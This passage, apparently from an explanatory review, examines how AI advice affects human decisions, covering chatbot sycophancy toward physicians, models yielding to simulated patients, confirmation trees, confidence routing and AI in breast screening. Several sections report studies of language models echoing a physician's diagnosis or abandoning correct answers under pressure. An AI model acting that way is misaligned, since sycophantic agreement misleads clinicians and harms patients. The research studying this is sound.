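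This behaviour is related to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users whether or not they are right. Everett and colleagues link sycophancy to training that rewards answers people rate highly, because people tend to prefer agreement. Lopez and colleagues point out that a user can see when a chatbot is agreeing with them, but a physician can't tell when a chatbot is presenting the physician's own diagnoses as its independent analysis.

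The earlier example shows the harm this does. A person who is right 75% of the time consults an independent AI that is right 80% of the time. Suppose the AI instead sees the person's answer and copies it in half of the cases where it would have disagreed.

| Out of 1,000 cases | Independent AI | AI that copies half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Person is wrong and the AI gives the right answer | 200 | 100 |
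| Person is right and the AI gives the wrong answer | 150 | 75 |
| Person and AI agree | 650 | 825 |
| Share of agreements in which both are right | 92% | 82% |
| Person's final accuracy, with the same switching rates as before | 78.8% | 76.9% |

Copying halves the benefit of the second opinion. It also makes agreement less informative, so a person who doesn't know about the copying will be too confident when the AI agrees. In the trial, 97% of the human-first physicians said seeing the chatbot's recommendations increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. Some of that increase was justified, since their scores rose, but some of it probably came from seeing their own answers again.

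Copying would also make automation bias look smaller. The person in the example would give up 15 right answers instead of 30, because the AI would contradict fewer of them. A hospital that tracked only this number would think its human-first workflow had improved.

### Withholding the physician's answer

To keep the model's analysis independent, the software can send the case without the physician's answer, store the analysis, and show it once the physician has recorded a decision. A separate request can then compare the two. Lopez and colleagues recommend a version of this for models that conform easily, in which clinicians get the model's own list of diagnoses before entering any of their reasoning. The physicians who pasted in only the case also got an independent analysis, though not by design.

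Withholding the physician's diagnosis from the chatbot has a drawback if the physician knows something that the written case leaves out. The physician could mostly avoid this by adding the missing observation to the case without the diagnosis drawn from it.

When the model has to see the physician's reasoning, starting the input with a statement of uncertainty can help. GPT-5 without extended reasoning included the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of its analyses when working alone and in 65.1% after seeing a misleading list. This drop disappeared when the physician's input began with a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning".

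Withholding the physician's diagnosis from the chatbot protects only its first analysis, because the physician can still argue with it afterwards. Lopez and colleagues tested this by having simulated clinicians argue for a different diagnosis. GPT-4o switched every time when it was initially wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, and 97% of the time when it was initially right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Its switching therefore hardly depended on whether the advice was right.

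GPT-5 without extended reasoning switched to the suggested diagnosis 86% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. With extended reasoning, the figures were about 26% and 6%. Extended reasoning therefore made the model less likely to switch but no better at telling right advice from wrong, as measured by d′, which was roughly 1.2 without it and 0.9 with it. The comparison is rough because the two versions did not start out wrong on the same cases.

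More recent models still give in to users. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models. Each diagnosed a case, then a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three more turns without adding any medical evidence. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23% of conversations. When the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 11% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 16%. Across the same conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis 42% of the time, usually to one the patient had not suggested, so the 16% understates the effect of the pressure.

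### Does it help if the model commits first?

The models in that experiment had already given a diagnosis before the patient objected, so answering first did not make them immune to the objection. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested commitment more directly. They asked models to decide whether code samples contained a security flaw, with the help of notes from a code-analysis tool. Some notes were false assurances that a safety check was present, and others were false alarms that one was missing.

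In one version, the model judged the code without the notes and then reconsidered its verdict after seeing them, as a person would in a human-first workflow. Accuracy on flawed code with false assurances rose by only about five points. True notes, which otherwise barely helped, raised accuracy by five points when the model judged first. Liu and Gao tried this with one model and did not repeat it on fresh data. The advice also came from a software tool, so a physician's opinion might influence a model more or less than these notes did.

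Checking the notes in a separate request worked better. The model compared each note with the code, and the main review then showed which notes the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of flawed and corrected code, accuracy with false assurances rose from 54% to 66%. A second model gained half as much, which could be chance. Merely telling the model to treat assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by seven points on new code, down from 18 points at first, and the gain was no longer statistically significant.

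The models were usually better at rejecting false alarms than false assurances. One model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. An alarm directs the model to a possible problem, while an assurance discourages it from looking for one. If the same holds in medicine, a chatbot may be least likely to question a physician who wrongly says a problem has been ruled out.

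### Asking several AI advisers

Another way to get a less dependent opinion is to ask more than one AI. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 people in Japan, who predicted someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. Participants made an initial prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and made a final prediction. The advisers were simple prediction models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

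Three advisers were better than one in two of the three tasks. In the income task, average accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task.

Agreement among the advisers had a strong effect. With three advisers, people switched to the majority's answer at the following rates when it contradicted their own:

| Task | All three agreed: switched to right advice | All three agreed: switched to wrong advice | Split two to one: switched to right advice | Split two to one: switched to wrong advice |
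|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

When the advisers agreed, people were much more willing to follow them but remained poor at telling right advice from wrong. Following a unanimous panel was still often sensible, because its answers were more likely to be right. With five advisers, a single dissenter cut the overall switching rate from 67% to 38% for reoffending and from 65% to 42% for dating. When the panel split three to two, the advice did not make people more accurate.

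The advisers in this experiment were decision trees trained on the same data and chosen so that their predictions varied. Chatbots that learned from similar text might share mistakes more often, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that they were right. If each chatbot also saw the physician's answer, they could all agree with the physician partly because they were repeating that answer. Organisations that consult several chatbots therefore have even more reason to withhold the person's answer from them.

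### A traffic light instead of a first decision

Other models can also check the chatbot's answer before a physician acts on it. Qazi and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a colour-coded traffic light. This rating averaged ratings from three language models of different families.

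Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the signals made no difference on the three cases with sound advice, they raised scores on the three with errors by about 15 points. That would be a large improvement, given that planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points across all six cases in the group's earlier trial, which used a different version of ChatGPT.

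This remedy takes less effort from physicians than deciding first, because the models do the extra checking and physicians can concentrate on the cases with a poor rating. It also resembles Liu and Gao's separate check, which worked better than instructions to be careful.

The benefit may well be smaller in a hospital. Half of the cases contained errors, so the warnings were relevant far more often than they would be with a good chatbot. The researchers also planted those errors, and other models may spot a planted error more easily than one ChatGPT makes itself, especially if they tend to make the same mistake. The physicians received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

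The trial had no group that decided first, so it can't show which remedy works better. The signals could also create a new form of automation bias. A physician who learns to slow down at a red light may check less when the light is green, much as the code-checking models accepted false assurances. If the three models share ChatGPT's mistake, a physician who sees a green light would be less likely to catch it than one who sees no signal.

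## Should the two judgements be kept separate, with another person settling disagreements?

When the AI contradicts a person's first decision, that person has to choose between the two answers. People do this badly, partly because one answer is their own. Berger and colleagues propose a hybrid confirmation tree, which gives the choice to another person who has not yet decided the case.

### How the tree works

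1. A person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, another person, the tie-breaker, judges the case and has the last word.

The first person never revises their judgement, so they have no AI advice to overrate or ignore. When there are only two possible answers, the tie-breaker must agree with either the first person or the AI.

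The final answer is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if exactly one of them is right and so is the tie-breaker. If all three make their errors independently and both people have the same accuracy, this gives:

accuracy = pH·pAI + pH²(1 − pAI) + (1 − pH)pAI·pH

Take the same person as before, who is right 75% of the time, and the same AI, which is right 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 cases:

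- Both are right in 600, and the answer stands.
- The person is right and the AI wrong in 150. The tie-breaker is right in 112.5 of these on average.
- The person is wrong and the AI right in 200. The tie-breaker is right in 150.
- Both are wrong in 50, and nobody notices.

Keeping the two judgements separate and having another person settle disagreements would give the correct answer in 86.25% of cases, compared with 78.8% when the person sees the AI's answer and revises. The first person and the AI disagree in 35% of cases, so this arrangement needs an average of 1.35 people per case.

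The improvement comes from how the tie-breaker settles disagreements. The tie-breaker judges the case, not the AI's advice. One who is right 75% of the time sides with the AI in 75% of the disagreements where the AI is right (the hit rate) and 25% of those where it is wrong (the false alarm rate), which gives a d′ of about 1.35. The people revising their own answers had a hit rate of 34% and a false alarm rate of 20%, a d′ of 0.43.

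The tree overrules the AI only when two people independently reach the opposite answer. Two people who are each right 75% of the time are both right in 56.25% of cases and both wrong in 6.25%, so when they agree they are right nine times out of ten. The tree is therefore more accurate than the AI alone only if the AI is right less than 90% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the tree is right only 91.9% of the time.

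### Why shared errors shrink the gain

Like the second-opinion formula, this one is too generous when people and AI systems find the same cases hard. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, modelled such overlap by letting the AI and the tie-breaker copy the first person's answer some of the time. They measured it with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two judges agree with how often they would agree by chance:

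κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that two judges agree no more often than chance would give for their accuracies, and 1 means that they always agree. If the person and the AI are both wrong in 100 of the 1,000 cases, as in the earlier variation on the example, they agree in 750 cases. Chance would give 650, so kappa is about 0.29. The tie-breaker may also share the first person's errors, and the last row of the table assumes a kappa of 0.4 between the two people.

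| | Disagreements | Tree | Person revises after seeing the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 35% | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| Person and AI share some errors | 25% | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| The two people share errors as well | 25% | 80.3% | 78.1% |

Shared mistakes do harm in two ways. When the person and the AI make the same mistake, they agree, and the case never reaches the tie-breaker. When the two people tend to make the same mistakes, the tie-breaker often repeats the first person's error and overrules the AI when it was right. In the last row, using a tie-breaker is barely more accurate than using the AI alone, and its lead over a second opinion has fallen from 7.5 points to about two.

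Berger and colleagues found overlap in all six datasets in that paper, which covered skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and predictions of rearrest. In five of the six, people's answers resembled each other's more than they resembled the AI's. Replacing one human voter with a machine should help most in that situation, and the tree did beat a vote among three people, by between 2.3 and 10.4 points, while using 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. It also beat votes among 15 people. But in all six datasets the AI alone was more accurate than the tree, as the model predicted from the measured overlap.

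The tree also lets an organisation choose which kind of error to risk, because most AI systems give a probability and somebody has to set the threshold for calling a case positive. In cancer screening, if the threshold is so low that the AI flags everything, one person saying "cancer" is enough to make that the final answer. If it is so high that the AI flags nothing, both people have to say "cancer". Thresholds in between are compromises, so a screening programme can lower the threshold to miss fewer tumours, accepting more false alarms, without retraining anyone.

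### Ten datasets

The evidence most relevant to a second opinion comes from the ten datasets already used here for the average switching rates, which contain 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. Berger and colleagues took the answers people had given without AI, paired every possible first person and tie-breaker on each case, and applied the rule. They compared the result with the answers people gave when they could see the AI's advice.

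The tree was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The table shows its lead in each dataset, in percentage points.

| Task | When people saw the AI's advice | Tree's lead (95% interval) | Cases needing a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest | After their own decision | 5.8 (4.6 to 7.1) | 38% |
| Skin cancer, 20 dermatologists | After their own decision | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 35% |
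| Deepfake videos | After their own decision | 4.6 (1.1 to 7.8) | 42% |
| Skin cancer, 109 clinicians | In a later phase, on the same images | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 33% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | At least two weeks later, on the same videos | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 20% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | At least two weeks later, on the same videos | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 25% |
| Fake hotel reviews | Before deciding (a separate group) | 6.7 (3.0 to 10.3) | 49% |
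| News headlines | Before deciding (a separate group) | 3.0 (−4.2 to 9.9) | 48% |
| Book reviews | Before deciding (a separate group) | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | 22% |
| Beer reviews | Before deciding (a separate group) | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.3) | 30% |

The main text gives the range of tie-breaks as 22% to 49%, but the supplement gives 20% for the expert endoscopists. The tree was ahead in all ten datasets, but the interval includes zero in four of them, so its consistent lead is more persuasive than most of the individual results.

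Only the top three rows test the tree against a human-first workflow, and there it led by 4.6 to 5.8 points. Its lead in the other seven datasets averaged under three points. The tasks and participants differed too, so this doesn't show that people use advice worse when they decide first. But it does suggest that an organisation that already asks people to record a first decision could do better by passing disagreements to a colleague than by asking the same person to think again.

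Part of the tree's lead comes from using more people: it had 1.2 to 1.5 per case, while the workflow with advice had one. A fairer test would give both the same labour, for instance by sending a case to a colleague whenever someone rejects the AI's advice. The ten datasets can't show how much of the 4.45-point lead would remain in such a test.

These experiments also only simulated the tree. The people treated as tie-breakers were answering an ordinary question and did not know that a colleague and an AI had disagreed about it. A real tie-breaker would know that the case was contested and might take more care over it. If the software showed the two answers, the tie-breaker might defer to the AI or to a senior colleague instead of judging independently. The first person might also put in less effort, knowing that the AI reads every case and that a colleague will settle disputes.

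### The tree follows more wrong answers

The tree kept people from seeing the AI's answer, but it was more vulnerable to the AI's mistakes than people who saw the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than people with AI advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people with no AI. When the AI was right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people with AI advice.

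The reason lies in the disagreements, which made up about a third of cases. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, people who saw the AI's advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while the tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, people who saw the advice kept their answer 80% of the time, but the tie-breaker backed the first person only 47% of the time. This is probably because the cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too.

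So the tree makes more use of the AI's correct answers but also accepts more of its wrong ones. It did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of the cases. If the two differences stayed the same, the tree would lose its advantage with an AI that was right less than about 53% of the time. Few organisations would buy such a system, but an ordinary system could perform that badly on an unusual group of patients or after a change of scanner.

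Whether this counts as a reduction in automation bias depends on the definition. No one in the tree sees the machine's answer, so the psychological mechanism of deferring to it is absent, but more of its errors become final decisions. If a hospital wants people in the workflow mainly to catch rare and serious AI errors, this design may not work better than a sceptical radiologist who can see the AI's marks on screen.

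### Who should break the ties

Five of the datasets recorded the same people with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues could sort them into low, middle and high performers and see how each kind of pair would do. The figures are the tree's lead, in percentage points, over giving AI advice to the first person.

| First person | Low-performing tie-breaker | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low performer | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
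| Middle performer | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| High performer | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

The tree performs slightly worse than ordinary advice when the tie-breaker is weak, but much better when the tie-breaker is strong, particularly for weak first readers. Berger and colleagues suggest having junior staff make the first decisions and senior staff settle the disagreements, so that expensive experts would handle only the minority of cases that need them.

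The true differences are probably smaller than in the table. Berger and colleagues ranked people by their unaided answers and then used those same answers in the simulation, so some of the "high performers" were lucky on those cases and their luck carried over into the results. But the advice to put the best person last would still be sensible if the gain were half as large.

The tree also performs poorly when people are near chance. For hotel reviews, unaided people identified fakes only 51.1% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. With these figures the formula gives the tree about 69%, because the tie-breaker is nearly guessing and overrules the AI in about half of disagreements. People who saw the AI's verdict together with a statement of its accuracy did about six percentage points better than the tree. For a task like this, it is better to persuade people to follow the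 AI, or to leave them out.

That comparison was part of a wider test of the tree against AI advice with explanations. The tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 conditions, but that count overstates its advantage. In three of the 11, people saw an explanation but not the AI's verdict, so they were hardly receiving advice. In four others, the chance that the tree's lead exceeded one percentage point was between 51% and 55%. The tree was less accurate in three conditions, all on the hotel reviews.

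### Using confidence to decide who decides

The tree gives the AI's judgement the same weight in every case, whether the AI is nearly certain or close to guessing. Other rules take its confidence into account. Some use past cases to set how much weight the person and the AI each get, which can work well but requires records of how each has performed. A simpler rule gives the whole decision to either the AI or the person, depending on how confident the AI is.

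Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind by checking whether statements written by an AI are true. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. For each sentence, their AI rater searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict, repeating the process 50 times. The most common verdict was its answer, and the share of runs giving that verdict was its confidence. When the confidence was 62% or lower, a majority vote of human raters replaced the AI's answer.

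| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The people were much less accurate than the AI overall, but they still improved the result. On the 280 sentences that fell below the threshold, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The gain was small because people decided only those sentences, 15% of the total. The researchers also chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to inflate the result.

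The raters were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%, so the tree's formula gives an accuracy of 89.2% if errors are independent, which they rarely are. The tree would therefore do no better than the confidence rule, which hands uncertain cases to people. It would also need about 1.3 human readings per sentence. The confidence rule needed about 0.8, even though several people rated each uncertain sentence. But a person approves every decision in the tree, while nobody looks at 85% of the sentences under the confidence rule. The confidence rule also fails badly if the AI is confidently wrong, because people don't see those cases.

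*Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard Medical School in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure of accuracy, but its help did not improve their average performance because they gave its output too little weight. Its help worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was uncertain. Rajpurkar therefore proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure themselves.

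In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, Rajpurkar gives his reason for separating the roles: "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves." That fits the switching rates in the ten datasets. But his proposal depends on clinicians knowing when they are unsure, and it moves the difficult judgement from the radiologist to whoever sets the AI's threshold.

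### Labels for testing an AI

Jain and colleagues also varied what human raters could see of the AI's work on the 280 uncertain sentences. Unaided raters were right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI had got right and 61.5% of those it had got wrong. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict together were right on 84% to 86% of the sentences it had got right, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters on those it had got wrong, so the gain and the loss cancelled out.

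Raters who saw the search results and quotations the AI had selected, without its reasoning or verdict, did better on the sentences the AI had got right (79.3%) and no worse on the others (64.0%). This resembles the house-price experiment, in which people who saw evidence without a recommendation repeated fewer of the AI's errors. Showing raters two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", also avoided the harm but didn't help them.

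The harm matters especially when the ratings are an answer key for testing an AI. Suppose an AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 sentences, and raters who have seen its verdicts accept 40 of the errors and label everything else correctly. The key lists 40 wrong answers as right, and the AI scores 94% instead of 90%. Raters working alone make mistakes too, but most of their mistakes lower an accurate AI's score, so they don't hide its weaknesses in the same way. Developers who want an accurate score should collect the human labels before anyone sees the AI's verdicts. They can then show the raters the verdicts and keep both sets of labels, which would reveal how much the AI changed the raters' labels.

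### Choosing a workflow for the task

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who doubted that automation bias is specific to automation, propose sorting tasks into four zones by the relative accuracy of the person and the AI and by how much their errors overlap. The formulas for the tree show why both factors matter. The table gives four invented tasks, with independent errors unless noted.

| Task | One person | AI alone | Tree | Vote of three people |
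|---|---|---|---|---|
| People clearly better than the AI | 85% | 70% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| AI slightly better | 75% | 80% | 86.3% | 84.4% |
| AI slightly better, with overlapping errors | 75% | 80% | 80.3% | 78.4% |
| AI much better | 75% | 95% | 91.9% | 84.4% |

Where people are clearly more accurate than the AI, human colleagues make the best second readers, and the AI is useful mainly because it is cheaper. Having another person settle disagreements helps most where people and the AI are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. If their mistakes overlap, this arrangement is hardly more accurate than the AI alone, so an organisation would need some other reason to use it, such as having a person answer for each decision. Where the AI is much more accurate, every arrangement that lets people overrule it on ordinary cases lowers accuracy.

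According to Medical Economics, an essay published in JAMA in August 2026 argues that this last case is medicine's likely future. The reasoning is that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also beats the two combined, so doctors who step in to correct it will probably make the results worse. The six datasets in which the tree trailed the AI support this argument. The DeepMind experiment is a counterexample, because people who were 12.6 points less accurate than the AI overall still improved on its results when they handled only its uncertain cases. The argument depends largely on the word "consistently", because an AI can be clearly better than people on average and still be worse on some group of cases. The practical question is whether anyone can identify that group beforehand.

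An organisation can't place a task in any of these rows without knowing how accurate its people are on their own, and it can't learn that once they all see the AI's answer first. It needs a sample of cases that staff and the AI answer separately, and someone must then establish the correct answers. One sample won't be enough, because both unaided accuracy and the effect of AI help can change. Between the first and last rounds of the DeepMind experiment, unaided raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7% as they gained practice. By the last round, seeing the AI's evidence, which had helped earlier, no longer made a significant difference, and seeing its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than working alone.

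## What has breast screening shown about AI as a second reader?

In large studies in Sweden and Germany, radiologists found more breast cancers when they worked with AI, and in the Swedish trial they did so with 44% fewer readings. These results are good evidence about whole workflows, but only a few of them show how radiologists respond when the AI is wrong.

Breast screening is probably the best real-world test of AI as a second opinion. In many European programmes, two radiologists already read every mammogram, so the AI has an obvious role and a fair standard of comparison. Researchers also eventually learn which women had cancer. A biopsy usually settles the question for women recalled for more tests, and cancer registries record the interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. The programmes are also very large, which matters because screening finds cancer in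 only about six of every 1,000 women.

Double reading leaves room for improvement. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures showing that the German screening programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers from 2011 to 2016.

### Computer-aided detection in the United States

The United States tried a version of the human-first workflow decades ago. Programmes there do not routinely double read mammograms, a radiologist told Diagnostic Imaging (2026), so computer-aided detection (CAD) software was a cheap way to get a second look. Radiologists were supposed to read the mammogram unaided, then turn on the software's marks, which showed suspicious spots, and check for anything they had missed.

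According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, the US regulator approved CAD for mammography in 1998, the public insurer Medicare was paying for it by 2002, and radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms by 2008. No evidence emerged that CAD helped in ordinary practice.

In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first large comparison, covering 43 facilities, seven of which used CAD. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reports that with CAD, specificity (the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or 30 more needless recalls per 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by about a fifth, and the cancer detection rate did not change. A follow-up with 1.6 million mammograms, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found a much smaller fall in specificity, from 91.9% to 91.4%,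 and no change in sensitivity, the share of cancers that radiologists caught.

In 2015 a team led by the radiologist Constance Lehman compared about 496,000 digital mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without it. CAD did not improve any measure of performance. Sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But among radiologists who had worked both ways, sensitivity was significantly lower when they used CAD. This is consistent with omission errors, in which radiologists miss cancers because they search less carefully where the software has marked nothing.

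These comparisons aren't proof, because they can't show whether radiologists read the mammograms before turning on the marks, as intended. A busy radiologist could have turned them on straight away. Many of the marks were also false, so even a radiologist who followed the instructions would have learned to dismiss them.

CAD did better when it replaced a second human reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reported a British trial of 31,057 women in which one reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers found 199. One reader with CAD recalled 3.9% of the women, compared with 3.4% for two readers.

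The unaided first read is now being proposed again. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a proposal that radiologists read without AI first and also document their impression before seeing the AI's output. Documentation improves on the CAD instructions, because radiologists can easily skip a first read that nobody records.

### Where the AI's answer comes in

Modern studies differ in when radiologists see the AI's output. MASAI is a randomised trial in southern Sweden, PRAIM is an observational study in the German national programme, and ScreenTrustCAD is a study at a Stockholm hospital. A smaller experiment in Strasbourg used the mammograms of 220 women.

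| | What the AI does | When radiologists see its output |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Scores each examination, decides whether one or two radiologists read it, and marks suspicious spots | The score before reading, the marks afterwards |
| PRAIM | Tags clearly normal examinations and raises an alert on highly suspicious ones | The "normal" tag before reading, the alert only after the radiologist has called the examination normal |
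| ScreenTrustCAD | Reads every examination independently | Only when radiologists discuss a flagged case |
| Strasbourg | Acts as the first reader and draws boxes around suspicious areas | Before the second reader decides |

MASAI and PRAIM are therefore both mixtures of the AI-first and human-first workflows.

### MASAI: sorting first, marks afterwards

The AI in MASAI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which made up about 7%. Radiologists knew the score before they looked at the images. The software also marked suspicious spots on examinations scoring 8 or above, but it hid the marks at first, and radiologists were instructed to turn them on at the end of their reading. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI.

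*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the detection results for all 105,915 women in the analysis. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds results on the cancers that appeared after screening.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
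| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate, because it indicates how many cancers screening missed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than in the control group. The rate in the AI group was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI workflow met the standard, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

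The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, so sensitivity with AI was 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5%. If all 76 extra cancers found at screening would otherwise have surfaced within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. Some of the gap may be due to chance. The rest of the extra cancers would have been found at a later screening or never caused harm, and treating harmless cancers is one of the main drawbacks of screening. Hernström and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring here, since most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones and the number of low-grade in situ cancers, the kind least likely to progress, was the same in both groups.

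The MASAI researchers designed their workflow to use automation bias. In their earlier safety analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain that they wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew an examination was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk.

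It is reasonable for a radiologist to use the score in this way. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found cancer in one of every 14 examinations that scored 10, and in about one of every 5,000 that scored 7 or less, so a faint shadow is more likely to be cancer in an examination that scored 10. In signal detection terms, the score moves the radiologist's response bias, c, in the direction the odds justify.

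The danger is that a radiologist will barely look at an examination with a low score. If this had happened often, interval cancers should have risen, particularly as only one person read most of these examinations. They didn't, which is the best evidence so far that a workflow like this can be safe. But this evidence only reflects the net effect, which would still look favourable if the AI had led radiologists to miss 20 cancers and helped them find 30 others.

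Recall decisions show more directly that radiologists did not simply obey the software. It flagged the riskiest 1% or so of examinations as "extra high risk", and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9%. In the safety analysis, 136 of the 189 women recalled from this group had cancer, so radiologists chose well among the flagged examinations. Neither report gives the number of women not recalled who later developed cancer, so the share of the group's cancers that radiologists caught is unknown.

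The effect of the marks is harder to assess. Radiologists were supposed to form a view before turning them on, as with CAD, but the published results cover only final decisions, so they can't show how often a mark changed a radiologist's mind or whether the change was right.

The gain in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have become used to the AI and trusted it more as they saw the results for women they had recalled. Growing trust could help while the software performs well, but Lång and colleagues warn that it could lead to over-reliance over time. A trial that recruited for 20 months is too short to rule that out.

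### PRAIM: an alert after the decision

The German study includes the closest thing to a human-first workflow in routine screening. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), 119 radiologists at 12 sites read the mammograms of 461,818 women. Two radiologists read each examination independently, and a consensus conference discussed any that either found suspicious. For each examination, each radiologist could choose whether to use viewing software with AI support. The AI group consists of the 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist read with that software.

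The software's "safety net" works in four steps:

1. The AI silently identifies the most suspicious examinations, about 1.5% of the total.
2. The radiologist reads the images without seeing this result.
3. If the radiologist calls the examination normal, an alert appears and shows the suspicious area.
4. The radiologist keeps or changes the decision.

The software therefore enforces the order, which the CAD instructions left to the radiologist. It also interrupts only when the two disagree.

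| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI identified the examination as highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed the decision | 1,077 |
| Programme recalled the woman | 541 |
| Tests confirmed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, whereas the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato's experiment, who also decided first, changed their minds in only 5% of disagreements. One likely reason for the difference is that the safety net's alerts were rare and worth attending to. They appeared for about one woman in 117, and at least 9% of those that radiologists saw concerned a cancer, roughly 15 times the usual rate in screening.

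Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers. These cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, most of the overall improvement. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, a gain of 17.6%, and the recall rate was slightly lower with AI.

Radiologists also accepted at least 873 alerts that led to no cancer diagnosis. Consensus conferences prevented most of these from leading to unnecessary recalls, since 536 of the 1,077 accepted alerts never led to a recall. The programme recalled the other 337 women without cancer, fewer than two for each cancer found this way. The AI group as a whole had about six such recalls for each cancer.

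It is not yet known how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right. If 50 of those women had cancer, the radiologists' hit rate would be 204 out of 254, or 80%, and their false alarm rate 873 out of 1,979, or 44%. If 200 had cancer, the hit rate would be about 50%, and the radiologists would seem far too reluctant to accept the AI's alerts. Eisemann and colleagues plan to examine the rejected alerts after two to three years of follow-up.

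### The "normal" tag

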